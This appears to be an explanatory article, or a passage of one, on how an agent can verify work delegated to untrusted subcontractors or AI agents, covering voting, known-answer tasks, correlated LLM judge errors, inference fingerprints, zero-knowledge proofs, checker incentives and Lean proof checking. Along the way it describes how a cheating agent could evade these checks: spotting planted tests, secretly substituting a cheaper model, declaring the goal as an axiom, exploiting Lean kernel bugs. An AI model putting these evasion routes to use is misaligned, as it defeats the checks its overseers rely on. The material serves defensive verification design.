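A known-answer invoice costs $0.20 to send again, and a program can check the result. But the method fails if the subcontractor can recognize the planted invoices, because it can then process those properly and guess the rest. Reusing the same invoices makes them easier to recognize, especially if subcontractors share information.

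Some tasks are easy to fake because the answer is nearly always the same. If a project tests whether large numbers are prime, a cheater can answer "no" every time and usually be right. Anderson suggests requiring extra output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation. Similarly, an agent that subcontracts a check for duplicate invoices could require the worker to return the closest earlier invoice it found for each one.

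### Credibility thresholds

Sarmenta combines voting and known-answer tasks by estimating the probability that each result is correct, which he calls its credibility. The project keeps collecting evidence until the credibility reaches a chosen threshold. The evidence can be matching results from other workers, known-answer tasks the original worker has passed, or both.

Suppose at most 20% of workers are saboteurs and the threshold is 99.9%. A result from an untested worker starts at 80%. If a worker has passed *k* known-answer tasks and the project blacklists those who fail, the credibility of its results is at least

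1 − (0.2/0.8) × 1/(*ke*),

where *e* is about 2.718. After six passes this is 98.5%. Two matching results from two such workers have a credibility of about 99.98%, which is enough to accept. Untested workers would need five matching results to reach the threshold, and a single worker would need to have passed 92 known-answer tasks. Combining a short test record with one repetition is far cheaper than relying on either alone.

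In a simulation with 200 workers, 20% of them saboteurs, Sarmenta reached an error rate of one in a million with about three times the minimum work. Majority voting would have needed more than 32 times the minimum. Silaghi and colleagues point out that these savings are at risk if a worker earns credibility first and cheats later. The calculation for matching results also assumes that workers make mistakes independently.

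### Workers that act together

Colluding workers can agree to return the same false result. Silaghi and colleagues consider saboteurs that cheat only when they know they have a majority. If three workers do each job and 10% of all workers collude in this way, the colluders hold a majority on 2.8% of jobs and can falsify all those jobs without losing a vote. If the same workers acted separately and each falsified 20% of its results, only about 0.12% of majority decisions would be wrong, and the many lost votes would expose them.

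One person can act as several colluders by opening many accounts or using a virus to control many computers, so BOINC's rule about separate owners is only as reliable as BOINC's ability to tell owners apart.

Silaghi and colleagues propose always collecting three results per job and waiting to choose between them until the project has seen how workers vote across many jobs. The project first identifies the workers that are often wrong on their own. If an apparently honest worker then loses a vote, the two that outvoted it become suspects, and the project repeats the job. This worked in simulations where most workers were honest and the colluders did not know about the method. A delegator can make collusion harder by choosing the second subcontractor at random and not telling either subcontractor who the other is.

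### Different models, same mistakes

Language models can return the same wrong answer without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies.

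The newest measurements show that this matters for checking. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. They measured the correlation between the judges' errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and one if the judges always fail together. With *n* judges and an average correlation *r*, the panel provides about as much independent evidence as

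*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. However many judges the delegator adds, this can never exceed 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of 1,000 whose votes have a correlation of 0.1 and are worth about ten independent ones.

On the same 400 pairs of responses, Hossain and colleagues found:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote accuracy |
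|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% (ties count as wrong) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| All six large models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Three leading models from three companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They still did better than the more diverse panels, whose greater independence did not make up for their lower accuracy. The majority vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the average member.

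The correlation greatly reduces the value of a second opinion. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a 0.56 correlation, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge disagrees with only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, instead of 92%. If transcription errors were equally correlated, a second invoice table would pay for itself only at error rates above 5.6%, instead of 2.2%, and the delegator would do better to check records directly.

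Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the test's reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every judge that gets the question right appears to make the same error. Randomly changing up to 10% of the reference answers had little effect on the small models' correlation, but the leading models make so few errors that wrong reference answers could explain more of their correlation.

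Other tasks show similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 numerical estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best judge alone.

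A second model can still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so some of the gain may come from that model being a better reviewer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) also found that checking for agreement between models can work better than using a model trained to grade reasoning steps, provided the models being compared make different enough errors.

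A model from another company does not reliably make different errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the original judge. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) had more success predicting shared errors by measuring how differently two models arrange their text. Across 38 models, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of their answers had almost no such effect.

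The delegator can measure the overlap by giving two candidate models the same 200 known-answer invoices. If each model gets ten wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same invoice only 0.5 times on average. If they instead make the same mistake on six invoices, a second transcription will catch only about four in ten errors. The known answers must come from a person or another reliable source, because answers agreed on by similar models would hide the shared mistakes the delegator is trying to find.

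## Machine-learning computation on strangers' hardware

A delegator that rents strangers' graphics processors (GPUs) to train or run a model can learn little from the result. A file of trained weights, the numbers that make up a model, looks much the same whether the provider trained for the agreed 8,000 steps or stopped at 6,000. BOINC would repeat the job on a second computer, which doubles the bill. But for some computations, checking an answer takes far less computation than producing it.

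The most useful example is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), because it makes up most of the computation in neural networks. For two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the ordinary method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way to check the result. To test a provider's claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, the delegator picks a vector *r*, a column of random zeros and ones, and computes both *A* × (*B* × *r*) and *C* × *r*. If the claim is true, the two results are equal. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only *n*² multiplications, and the test requires three such products, so it takes about 3*n*² multiplications.

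Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The provider returns *C* with the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13), but the last number should be 12. There are four possible vectors:

| *r* | *B* × *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | *C* × *r* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Yes |
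| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Yes |

For matrices of any size, a wrong product passes one round at most half of the time. A wrong entry lies in some column of *C*, and a coin toss determines the matching number in *r*. Whatever the rest of the vector contributes, the error can cancel out for only one of the two outcomes. With a new random vector for each of 20 rounds, the probability that a wrong product passes every round is at most 1/2²⁰, about one in 1,049,000. A correct product always passes. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 1 billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion for redoing the product.

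The delegator must choose *r* after the provider has handed over *C*, because a provider that knew *r* could construct a wrong answer that passes. The test also assumes exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded numbers. It checks only one product, while a model chains together thousands with other operations in between.

### Two providers and a referee

If two providers return different answers, the delegator knows that at least one is wrong but not which. Volunteer projects settle this by running the task on more computers and taking a vote. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses refereed delegation, in which a referee finds the first operation where the two runs differ and redoes only that operation. The delegator can be the referee even if it couldn't run the whole model itself.

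Suppose the job is 8,000 training steps. Each provider saves a snapshot of the model every 400 steps and sends the referee a hash of each one. The hashes match up to step 2,400 and differ at step 2,800. Both providers rerun those 400 steps, saving a snapshot every 20 steps, and then rerun the 20 steps in which the snapshots first differ. This narrows the disagreement to a single training step.

For that step, each provider lists every operation with hashes of its inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first entry that differs. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the agreed model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to an earlier result that both accepted. The referee has to run the operation itself only if they agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. A provider can't alter its list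 partway through, because each snapshot's hash is computed from that list.

In this example, each provider reruns 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. As long as one provider is honest, its answer always wins. If all of them return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the delegator accepts it. The method therefore depends on hiring providers that are unlikely to collude or to rent from the same data center.

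It also requires honest providers to get bit-for-bit identical results, which ordinary GPUs don't guarantee. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different GPUs add long lists of numbers in different orders, so two honest providers would produce different hashes, and the referee would find one of them at fault.

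Arun and colleagues replaced the usual operations with versions that always add numbers in the same order. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these made inference (running the trained model) take 98% longer and fine-tuning 126% longer. With two providers, verified inference uses about four times as much computing time as an ordinary run. The replacements supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, while large models usually run at lower precision on many GPUs. The overhead for a current large model could therefore be quite different.

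*TAO* (2025) gives each operation an error tolerance, so results need not be identical. Its dispute procedure narrows the disagreement to one operation, then checks the result against a mathematical bound on rounding error or, if that bound is too loose, puts it to a committee vote. Providers can therefore use ordinary software, but a deliberate error smaller than the tolerance may pass.

### Fingerprints of a model's internal numbers

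A delegator that holds a copy of the model can check a single provider with much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider records a fingerprint of the numbers inside the model while the model generates text.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before Llama 3.1 8B chooses each token, its last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the 128 largest numbers from the current list and packs their positions and values into 258 bytes. Storing the full lists for all 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least.

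To check the fingerprint, the delegator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the same 128 numbers. This is much faster than generating the text, because a GPU can process all the tokens together once the text exists. The delegator rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 numbers have a different exponent (the part of a stored number that sets its scale) or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

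In Ong and colleagues' experiments, honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction always to praise tacos produced at least 67, and swapping in another model produced at least 125. They found no false acceptances or false rejections, but they set the thresholds partly from the same experiments, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the method would do on new models and hardware.

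Prime Intellect, the company that developed TOPLOC, used it in a real training run, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025). The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Outside contributors' machines generated the attempts at math and coding problems, and the company's own cluster updated the model. The contributors' machines did about four and a half times as much computation as the cluster.

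Making the fingerprints slowed the contributors' machines by about 1%. The company's validators checked randomly selected submissions, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the contributor lost its place in the pool and part of its stake. The company says checking is up to 100 times faster than generation. At that speed, a delegator could check every job in about 1% of the time it took to generate, and would need random selection only to save that time.

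A fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text. A provider can generate the text with a small model, run it once through the large one and submit a valid fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore also checked the probability that the large model assigned to each token. Text from a smaller model contains unusually many tokens that the large model would almost never pick.

A contributor might also cut answers short to save computation, so the validators accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with a stop marker to which the model gave a probability above 10%. To keep contributors from picking easy problems, a formula based on the machine's address and the training step chose the problems for them.

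Smaller deviations are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues found only a narrow margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of the same model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) argues that a fingerprint of the last layer alone can't establish that the provider ran the whole computation. *DiFR* (2025) tests newer fingerprints that detect low-precision models more accurately for the same amount of data. A companion method that checks the chosen tokens instead reliably catches models cut down to 4-bit numbers, but sometimes misses a slightly wrong randomness setting when honest providers use varied hardware.

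All these checks require the delegator, or someone it trusts, to have the model's weights and the full prompt. They suit openly published models and a company's own models running on rented machines.

### Proofs that need no second run

A cryptographic proof lets an agent check a provider's work without a second provider or a copy of the model. The provider produces a file showing that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, and anyone can check the file. The proof is called succinct if it is much smaller than the computation, and zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else, such as the model's weights.

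*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three building blocks, including commitments and the sumcheck protocol. The provider first commits to the weights and intermediate results with a short fingerprint, so that it can't change them later. The checker then uses the sumcheck protocol to verify the matrix products, whose entries are all sums. In each round the checker sends a random number and the provider replies with a short formula, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a million terms therefore takes 20 rounds. As in Freivalds' test, the provider has to commit to its answer before it sees the random numbers.

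Other operations, such as exponentials, are awkward to express as sums and products, so the provider instead proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table. The provider usually replaces the checker's random numbers with a hash of everything sent so far, so it can make the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Proving is slow because the provider must account for every intermediate value using whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips handle poorly. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time.

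In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated the overhead of a proof at 10,000 times the original computation or more. That overhead has since fallen considerably. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds using one GPU. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover. Anthropic's FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for any one token. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary server takes to process the same text as input.

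Training takes more computation to prove. Xia and colleagues report that proving one fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, without proving the training steps. This is closer to what a buyer of a trained model wants to know.

| System | Model size (parameters) | What the proof covers | Proving time | GPU |
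|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Processing 2,048 tokens | 803 s | A100 |
| Sable | 32 billion | Processing 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | Window of 1,024 tokens | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | H100 |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 122–249 s | A100 |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Audit on 512 tokens | 131 s | A100 |

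By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the one token that follows the window, while a Sable proof covers every token of a reply and the stopping rule. FlashProve hides the model's weights and produces files of about 18.8 megabytes. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 mebibytes. Each Sable proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reveal them, so Sable is suitable only for openly published models.

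A proof makes undetected cheating very unlikely. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim survives a given round of the protocol at about 1 in 2¹⁰³, under standard cryptographic assumptions. But the provider has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number versions score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and grade-school math.

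Whole-number models could also help refereed delegation, because sums of whole numbers don't depend on the order of addition. Two honest providers running Sable's version would therefore get identical results, down to the last bit. When serving 32 requests at once, Sable's version generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the model's normal arithmetic and proves a random sample of the work. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation without being caught. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is far from practical for large models.

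Solberg prices a proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If each invoice took that many tokens, proving the whole batch would cost $64. The proofs would stop a subcontractor from secretly using the $20 model. The random audits described earlier would do the same for about $11 a batch, and they also catch the agreed model's mistakes. Proofs are more useful when the delegator has no reference, such as a scan, to check the result against, or can't penalize the subcontractor for cheating.

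### Trusting the chip

The way to confirm which program ran with the least overhead is to have the hardware report it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor measures the software loaded at launch and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The delegator compares this attestation with the measurement it expects, which reveals any change to the measured software. The chip also encrypts the program's memory so the machine's owner can't read or alter it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the slowdown from these protections to encrypted transfers between processor and GPU and to delays in starting each operation. It also notes that NVIDIA's H100 leaves the GPU's own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, which the next generation corrects. The delegator has to trust the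 chip makers and the secure part of the main processor. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. This matters more on strangers' hardware than in a large cloud company's data center, because the person with an incentive to cheat has physical access to the machine.

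### Checkers who stop checking

Fingerprints and disputes only work if someone checks the results. Prime Intellect ran its own validators, but an open marketplace may have to pay strangers to check other strangers' work. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes TrueBit, a system designed for this situation. A "solver" does a job for a fee, anyone may challenge the answer, and a blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) settles the dispute much as Verde's referee does.

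It is hard to give checkers an incentive to examine the work. If the delegator pays a fixed fee, a checker can approve everything without looking at it. If the delegator pays only for errors found, and the threat of checking keeps solvers honest, checkers find nothing, earn nothing and leave. Solvers can then cheat without being caught. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma, a term first used for blockchain operators who had to verify other people's transactions without pay.

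TrueBit gives checkers a reason to keep checking by making solvers submit a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks. The solver first commits to two answers, one right and one wrong. A random number then determines which one the solver must present. This number is drawn partly from a secret the solver fixed in advance and partly from the next entry on the blockchain. Checkers must decide whether to challenge the answer before they learn if the error was planted. Those who catch a planted error share a jackpot, and the delegator still gets the right answer.

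The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. If checking a task costs $1, a lone checker needs a jackpot of $1,000 to break even. The solver knows when an error is planted and can claim a share as well, so the jackpot really has to be $2,000. If *k* parties claim it, each receives

*J* / 2^(*k* − 1),

where *J* is the full jackpot. Three claimants get a quarter each, and the rest stays in the fund. A checker who files several claims under different names therefore never earns more than with a single claim.

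If honest checkers choose tasks at random and each task gets five of them on average, a wrong answer escapes them all less than 1% of the time. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that to attract that many checkers to TrueBit, their verification system, delegators would have to pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of each task's cost. A Sable proof needs no checkers and now takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, so TrueBit is no cheaper than the proof at the top of that tax range.

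*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes hiring several solvers for each task instead of using TrueBit's planted errors and jackpots. Each solver must submit an answer, so none can simply do nothing. *VeriLLM* (2025) pays checkers who agree with the accepted verdict and fines those who don't. Its analysis assumes that each checker is honest independently of the others, with probability above one half. AI checkers built on similar models may not meet this assumption.

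Planted errors are easier to use when the delegator runs the scheme itself. Suppose it hires another agent to check all 1,000 invoice records against their scans, and the full check costs that agent $500. The delegator secretly alters ten records and pays slightly more than $50 for each one the agent corrects. An agent that checks only half the records will find about five of the errors and earn about half as much. Because the delegator pays only for the right value, the agent gains nothing by flagging every record. Known-answer tasks work the same way but test the worker instead of the checker.

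### A correct run of the wrong job

A delegator can know that the agreed program ran without knowing whether its output is good. If the specification names a model that misreads 5% of invoices, a subcontractor processing 1,000 invoices can deliver 50 wrong records, each with a valid proof that the agreed model produced it.

In the INTELLECT-2 run, separate programs graded the math answers and tested the code. Contributors' machines ran the generated code, and the check Jaghouar and colleagues describe for the reported scores only required them to fall within set limits. A contributor who ran exactly the right model could perhaps still report a false score. Song likewise says that FlashProve-Next does not prove that information from outside tools is true, so a model that reads a false web page can produce a fully proven summary of it.

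A proof also doesn't show that the delegator gave the right instructions. If the delegator asks for the invoice dates but needs the due dates to schedule its payments, the subcontractor can prove that it processed all 1,000 invoices exactly as instructed, and the delegator will still pay its bills on the wrong days.

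## A thousand agents and a proof checker

A mathematical proof is a deliverable that a program can check completely. It shows that the result itself is true, whoever found it, unlike a proof that a provider ran the agreed model.

People can take months to check a proof. Anthropic gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a question from one reviewer exposed a gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. The published proof is 129 pages long.

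In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the statement and the proof in the assistant's language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result.

For example, Lean can check a proof that 0 + *n* = *n* for every whole number *n*. It defines addition by two rules: *n* + 0 = *n*, and *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. If 0 + *n* = *n*, the second rule gives 0 + (*n* + 1) = (0 + *n*) + 1 = *n* + 1. The kernel checks both steps and the rule of induction that extends them to every *n*. If the author leaves out a step or gets one wrong, the kernel rejects the proof.

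In *Lecture 14*, notes from a course at MIT, Subramanian (2026) describes this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The delegator no longer has to work out what kind of subcontractor it has. An incapable one submits proofs that fail. One that uses a cheap model to cut costs gets paid only if the model finds a correct proof, and then the delegator has lost nothing. A hostile one can't hide a false step among millions of true ones, because the kernel checks every step. The delegator needs neither random audits nor a stake.

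### Dividing a proof among agents

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People sometimes commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem.

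Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a lab at Columbia University, describes it as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent facing a hard theorem could split it into easier statements and prove that the theorem followed from them. Other agents could then look up the unproved statements and start proving them. Because the platform kept statements and proofs in separate files, an agent could rely on a statement that another agent was still trying to prove.

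Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. On the last day, however, a reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. A bad review of an intermediate statement like this one wastes effort but does not lead to a false acceptance, because the kernel will not accept a proof of a false lemma.

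In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), Martin and colleagues reported a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. They gave the team 60 statements to prove: the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also gave it the definitions those statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project. The lead's job was to split up the problem and assign the parts.

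The helpers claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. Each one wrote its proofs on its own branch, a separate copy of the project's files, and checked them with Lean. It then submitted a merge request, a proposal to add its changes to the shared main branch. A grader checked the proofs there, so the team did not have to rely on a helper's claim that a statement was done.

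The second team finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first, and its proof was a seventh as long. The second team's larger size doesn't explain all of these reductions, since its agents also ran a newer model and started with lemmas that the first team had to find.

### From "Proved" to accepted

At 10 p.m. on the eleventh day of the first run, Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. One of the agents told the team that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The platform had compiled each proof separately, assuming that the statements the proof relied on were true. If one agent had proved A by assuming B, and another had proved B by assuming A, both proofs would have compiled without establishing either theorem.

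The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, outside the platform. A day later it built them as a single project, with the build configured to fail if any proof was missing or relied on an unapproved axiom. The team then ran two outside tools. Comparator checks that a proof establishes exactly the statement in a reference file, and nanoda is an independent version of the kernel written in another programming language. Both accepted the proof.

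A delegator can ask for the same treatment. Lean's package page gives a configuration for comparator that lists a challenge file, a solution file, the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use. The challenge file states the theorems in full, with placeholders for the proofs, and the subcontractor supplies the solution file. The delegator should write the challenge file because it is in effect the specification, and a subcontractor that writes it can choose something easier to prove.

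Checking a proof this size takes far less time than writing it, but it requires a powerful computer. A clean build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on 96 processor cores with 512 gibibytes of memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to prove the theorem in Lean, tried the build on his own machine, which ran out of memory. He recalls in a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a large enough machine. A buyer that distrusts its supplier should instead rent a machine from a third party.

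Lean also doesn't check some qualities the delegator may care about. Claude itself judged that the first proof is not readable as mathematics and that roughly two in five of the theorem statements in its proof files repeat one in another file. When Lean and Mathlib, the community library the proof builds on, were later upgraded, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. These flaws don't make the theorem less true, but a delegator that wanted a library others could extend would have had to put readability and reuse in the specification and find another way to check them.

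### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel can't tell whether the delegator asked for the right theorem. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct and compiles:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A delegator that posted it as a job would wait forever for a proof. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the delegator accidentally restricted the theorem to positive numbers below zero, it would get a valid proof at once, because there are no such numbers.

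Someone who knows Lean can read the short statement above in a minute. It uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and experts have checked Mathlib's definitions of all three. The agents also had to define far more advanced objects, often in restricted forms, but a mistake in those definitions can't weaken the final theorem because its statement doesn't use them. A reader can therefore trust 13 million lines of machine-written proof after reading very little of it.

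Other theorems take much longer to state. The company Axiom Math has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Xena reports that the file stating the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including those of the sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully.

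He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. This is a good argument against most accidental errors, but it doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true. A delegator with limited capacity for human review should use it on the 5,600 lines of definitions and let the kernel check the proof.

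A supplier can also attach a valid proof of something other than its main claim. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes an October release of 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but according to Xena, the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean would have caught this kind of mistake if the code had covered the faulty argument.

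That proviso matters because the release had 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said the code covered the main results. Buzzard adds that nobody has yet checked the whole collection systematically, though he has no reason to expect failures.

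The same question came up again in December. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) covers six OpenAI papers on spaces with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also argue that infinitely many exist, but the checked theorem does not cover that.

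### Axioms and the checker itself

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. A dishonest subcontractor could declare the theorem it was hired to prove as an axiom, and the code would still compile. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the delegator should reject any proof that uses an axiom beyond those three.

*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. Lean can evaluate an expression by its logical definition or, if the proof's author chooses to trust it, by running compiled code. The two methods disagreed on one function that cuts out part of a text. The definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code gave the whole original. Trail of Bits used this to "prove" that an empty text equals a non-empty one.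 Because anything follows from a contradiction, it could then prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean displayed its usual check marks, but the list of axioms included a fourth, for trusting the compiler.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. The disproof had no missing steps, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* says that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report of the underlying bug. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug could be used to get a false proof even past comparator. Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

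An honest author is very unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an agent that earns money for every accepted proof has a reason to look for one, and AI tools have become good at finding them. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends different ways to validate a proof depending on whether its author is you, someone you trust or someone trying to trick you. For work from a stranger, the delegator should run an up-to-date checker on its own clean copy. The checker should run in a separate process from the author's code, because Lean files can run programs while they compile, and the notes for an earlier July 2026 release of Lean warn that malicious ones can make the system accept a bad proof. A second kernel adds protection because an attacker then needs a flaw in both.

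### A proof for every action

Delegators often hire agents to take actions, such as making a payment or a booking. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes checking each action before it happens. The two sides write their agreement as precise conditions, and the hired agent must attach a Lean proof to every tool call showing that the call cannot break those conditions. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The Airlock also holds the money and documents, so the agent can use them only through calls that pass this check.

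The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. Each tool comes with a description *D* of what may happen when an agent uses it. If the system is in state *s* and the agent makes a request *i*, then *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that state *s*′ may occur during or after the call. With *C* for the contract's conditions, the agent must prove that

at least one *s*′ satisfies *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′), and every such *s*′ satisfies *C*.

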